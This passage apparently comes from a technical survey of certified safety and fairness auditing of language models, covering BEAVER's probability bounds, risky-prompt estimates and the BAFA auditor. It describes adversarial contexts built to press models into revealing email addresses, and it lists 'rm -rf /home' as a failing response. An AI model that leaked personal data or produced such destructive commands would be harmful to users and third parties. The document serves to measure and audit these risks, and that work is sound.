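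Comparing single responses can also exaggerate bias. If a model disparaged men and women at the same rate of 10%, exactly one response in a pair would be disparaging 18% of the time. A detector that flagged every such pair would report bias in a model that treats both groups identically. But if a yes-or-no outcome differs in at most 7% of pairs, the two groups' rates differ by at most 7 percentage points.

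The *Lumos* paper rewrites this certificate as a short program and sets the number of samples to 1,000. That sample count would raise the highest possible lower bound from 0.93 to 0.996.

### Certain bounds for one prompt

Sampling reveals little about rare responses. As Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of harm is zero if no sampled response is harmful. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, instead compute bounds from the model's token probabilities. The probability of a response $t_1 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $x$ is the product

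$$\mu(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[\,t_i \mid x,\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}\,].$$

BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty one, with initial bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that a response passes a given check. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable unresolved text.
2. If the text is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add the extended texts to the tree.
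3. If the text is finished, run the check on it. If it passes, add its probability to the lower bound. If it fails, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Stop when every unresolved text has a probability no greater than a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

This is branch and bound with partial responses instead of boxes. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that taking the most probable text first reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible model runs.

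In their example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the check forbids any response that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the path of the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight model runs:

| Response | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | passes |
| `ls` | 0.18 | passes |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | passes |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | fails |
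| All others | 0.33 | unresolved |

The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

The check can be any deterministic procedure that needs only the finished response, such as a text search, a code analyser or a toxicity classifier. The *Lumos* paper describes BEAVER as requiring that no later text can undo a violation. The revised BEAVER drops this requirement but saves work where it holds. In the example, it could immediately reject every response that starts with `rm` or `chmod`, which would lower the upper bound to 0.83.

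BEAVER checks one response at a time, so it cannot compare two responses directly. It could still bound the probability of a favourable response to each of two versions of a prompt, one about a woman and one about a man. If the bounds were 0.58 and 0.62 for the woman's version and 0.70 and 0.72 for the man's, the ratio of the woman's probability to the man's would lie between 0.81 and 0.89. If the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", one model run gives its probability outright. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test a fairness condition.

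BEAVER works best when a model concentrates its probability on a few short responses. In a test with email addresses of at most 16 tokens, it needed 15 to 26 model runs per prompt, and its lower and upper bounds were at most 0.043 apart on average. In a toxicity test with responses of up to 32 tokens, it needed about 540 runs, and the bounds for the model Gemma 3 12B averaged 0.03 and 0.32.

On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did. But that method, like BEAVER, had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it could only add up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. Ordinary statistical sampling is a stronger baseline. It could draw about 17 full responses with the same 540 model runs. If 60% of a model's responses to a prompt are toxic, 17 samples will almost always establish at 95% confidence that the probability of toxicity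 exceeds 10%.

Even BEAVER's bounds are not perfectly reproducible. Three to six of 300 prompts changed category between two runs with the same settings because the computed token probabilities varied slightly.

### From one prompt to many

Wadhwa and colleagues then drew 300 random prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with an adversarial context, meaning instructions that pressed the model to comply. The privacy task had 50 requests with 200 contexts each, or 10,000 prompts. Each request listed five people's email addresses and asked for a sixth person's. A response failed the check if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of the company's emails.

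They call a prompt *risky* if the probability that a response passes is below 0.9, so the model has more than a 10% chance of giving a forbidden address. They count a prompt as risky only if BEAVER's upper bound is below 0.9. The prompts are independent draws, so the number of risky ones yields a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share in the whole distribution. At 95% confidence, the intervals were:

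| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45% to 57% | 29% to 40% | 14% to 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% to 54% | 33% to 45% | 90% to 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% to 60% | 34% to 46% | 83% to 91% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47% to 58% | 27% to 38% | 26% to 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% to 56% | 46% to 57% | 90% to 96% |

In the privacy test, the lowest of the five models' lower bounds was 42.6%, so at least 42% of contexts were risky for every model. All five lower bounds hold together with at least 87.5% confidence. The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, but the other columns contradict this. The lower bounds are also valid for the true share of risky prompts, but the upper bounds are not, because some undecided prompts may be risky.

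These prompts were designed to cause leaks, so the 42% does not apply to ordinary use. Some addresses closely follow the person's name, so a model could guess them without having memorised them.

A share of risky prompts only counts how many prompts cross a cut-off, so it does not average over both sources of randomness. *Lumos* reports experiments that come closer to a selection rate. Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER on 50 random prompts, averaged the lower and upper bounds separately, and widened the resulting interval with a concentration inequality that uses the observed variance. For a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, the probability of *not* revealing an address was between 0.52 and 0.76, averaged over ten such tests. Sampling one response per prompt gave 0.94 to 0.99. The sampled responses came from the model's default settings, whereas BEAVER covered everything the model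 could generate, so an auditor needs to know which settings the deployed system uses.

Exact probabilities would also reduce the number of prompts needed to estimate a selection rate. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a single answer has a variance of 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from the model's random choice of response and 0.04 from the choice of prompt. If BEAVER supplied each prompt's exact probability, only the 0.04 would remain, so about a fifth as many prompts would give the same precision.

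Models that reason before answering complicate this, because there are too many possible long chains of reasoning to enumerate. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains per prompt and used BEAVER only on the answer that followed each one. For one model, nine of ten programming prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The bounds are certain for each sampled chain, but any conclusion about the whole prompt is statistical.

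### Choosing which texts to query

Outside auditors often pay for each query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which reduces the number of queries by choosing them one batch at a time. BAFA audits models that return a numerical score, such as a rating of how toxic a comment is. Its fairness measure is the difference between two groups' *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

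The auditor starts with a fixed pool of texts with known labels and groups, and queries a small sample of them. BAFA then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores obtained so far to within a tolerance. It trains one to maximize the AUC difference over the pool and the other to minimize it. The two resulting AUC differences are the endpoints of an interval. BAFA next queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the interval is narrow enough.

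Hartmann and colleagues used two pools of about 50,000 texts and counted the queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a target. They compared this count with the count for random sampling stratified by group.

| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
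| | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving is large for strict targets and modest for loose ones. A real auditor does not know the true error and has to rely on BAFA's interval to decide when to stop. For the toxicity classifier, the interval contained the true value in at least 95% of rounds. For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so in only 33% to 37% of rounds, although it missed by about 0.01 on average. The interval is guaranteed only if the small models can imitate the audited one closely and the training finds the true extremes, and neither condition is certain. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the small models differ in design from the audited one.

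The interval also covers only the fixed pool of texts, not the population they came from. BAFA uses one score per text, so it does not measure randomness in the model's answers.

### Access to the model

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Sampling responses, including certificates with random or mixed prefixes | Text responses |
| Certificates with noisy embeddings | The ability to enter embeddings directly, so usually the weights |
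| BEAVER's bounds for one prompt | Next-token probabilities |
| Extending BEAVER's results to a distribution of prompts | Random prompts, with no further access |
| BAFA | A score for each queried text |

Wadhwa and colleagues limit BEAVER to models with public weights and to developers testing their own models. In principle, an interface that returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens could be enough, because BEAVER already discards unlikely tokens and keeps their probability in the upper bound. The interface would also have to let the auditor supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue.
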